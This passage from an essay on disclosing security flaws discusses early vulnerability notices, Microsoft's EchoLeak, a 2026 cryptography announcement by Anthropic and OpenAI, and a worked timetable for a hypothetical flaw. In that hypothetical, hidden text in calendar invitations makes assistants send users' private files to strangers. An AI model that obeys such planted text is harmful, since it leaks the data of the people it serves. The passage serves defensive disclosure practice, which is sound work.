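Project Zero mainly wanted the notice to help companies that build other vendors' software into their products. These companies could see that a fix was coming and prepare to install it. The notice also lets anyone measure how long the vendor takes to fix the flaw. If Halderman had been able to publish such a notice in July 2021, officials in other states would have known almost a year earlier that the ImageCast X had a problem, though not what it was.

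Willis expected early notices to draw attention to unfixed bugs, but did not think they would help attackers, since everyone knows that complex software has vulnerabilities. AI has probably made it less safe to assume that notices don't help attackers, because an attacker can set many agents to search a product as soon as its name appears. A notice about a large product such as ChatGPT still reveals very little, but one about a small program with a single function could reveal a lot.

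A notice with only names and dates also leaves customers unsure what to do. While it was fixing EchoLeak, Microsoft could have advised cautious customers to stop Copilot from reading email from outside their organisation. That would have protected them, but it would also have shown attackers roughly where to look. When a precaution reveals the method, the finder and coordinator have to judge whether enough customers would follow the advice to justify the risk of publishing it.

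### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI used a version of this split for a much larger problem. On 5 December 2026 they announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods, the exact dates of discovery and the names of the affected algorithms.

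They did give a remedy, which is to move to newer "post-quantum" standards that use different mathematics without these weaknesses. Both companies planned to move their own systems by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had previously planned. Organisations can make the same change without knowing how an attack works, which is the best argument for publishing a warning without details. Telling a vendor first would not have worked, because the weaknesses are in the mathematics and no single company could patch them.

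The warning still caused confusion. On 2 December, before the companies spoke publicly, three federal bodies announced that there was no immediate and widespread threat. The same day, one of the three, the NSA, called the discoveries "a significant threat" in a separate notice. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets. Readers had no details they could use to check either notice. The agencies and companies could have avoided some of the confusion by publishing one agreed statement on the first day.

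The companies were right to withhold the methods, but they cannot keep them secret indefinitely. They wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs". If the chance of rediscovery were 50% a year, somebody else would have about a one-in-three chance of finding the weaknesses between the announcement and the end of June 2027. Many organisations will take longer than that to switch.

The arrangement is weakest on accountability. Two companies and one government hold the details and have not said when they will publish them. Without the dates of discovery, outsiders cannot work out how long users went without a warning. The companies and the government could have addressed this without helping attackers by having an independent group of cryptographers examine the findings and by promising to publish the dates once most of the important systems had switched.

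### One flaw, three vendors

Suppose a visitor to a public hacking event finds that hidden text in a calendar invitation can make an AI assistant send a user's private files to a stranger. The attack works in about 60 of 100 attempts on hosted assistants from three vendors, A, B and C. A and B reply to a report of the flaw within two days, but C does not reply.

Publishing everything immediately would warn users, but it would also give attackers a working method against all three products. Waiting until all three vendors had fixed the flaw would let C's silence decide when A's and B's customers heard about it, if they ever did. A fixed timetable avoids both problems:

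1. **Day 0.** The finder sends the same report to all three vendors and CERT/CC, perhaps through FLARE-AI, and gives day 45 as the publication date. Involving CERT/CC from the start is better than waiting to see who answers, since its own 45 days begin only when it first tries to contact the vendors. The event's organisers keep the date and the vendors' names but delete the hidden text.
2. **Day 7.** The finder publishes a notice that names the three products and gives the dates. It does not mention calendars.
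3. **Days 8 to 44.** A and B repair their products. The finder repeats the 100 attempts on each and adds variants, so that a filter that blocks only the original wording does not pass. CERT/CC keeps trying to reach C, and may ask CISA for a contact there.
4. **Day 45.** The finder and CERT/CC explain what the flaw does, publish the test results for each product and state that C has not replied. They tell C's customers to disconnect their calendars, but withhold the hidden text.
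5. **Day 75.** They publish the rest, whether or not C has acted.

A and B do not have to delay their repairs to protect C's customers. With downloadable software, the first vendor's patch could show attackers how to break into other vendors' products. A and B run their assistants on their own computers, so attackers have no patch to study.

The hardest decision is whether to publish on day 45. A skilled attacker may be able to rebuild the attack from the description, and some of C's customers will not see the warning. But those who do see it can protect themselves in a few minutes, and C has given no sign that more time would help. If C answered on day 40 with a credible plan and asked for two more weeks, the finder should probably agree and update the public notice with the new date. CERT/CC doesn't coordinate every report, so it might decline this one, and the finder would then have to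 manage the timetable without its help.

If attackers started using the flaw in the meantime, the finder should issue the warning within a week instead, as Anthropic and Google do in such cases. C might also have to report the attacks under EU law, but only once it knew about them.

The timetable should depend on the flaw. If the three assistants cited laws that don't exist, the finder could publish everything on day 0. If a prompt reliably produced instructions for a biological weapon, C's customers could not protect the possible victims by changing a setting. The finder should then publish the failure rate and the fact that C has not responded on day 45, but never share the prompt with anyone except CERT/CC and the vendors.
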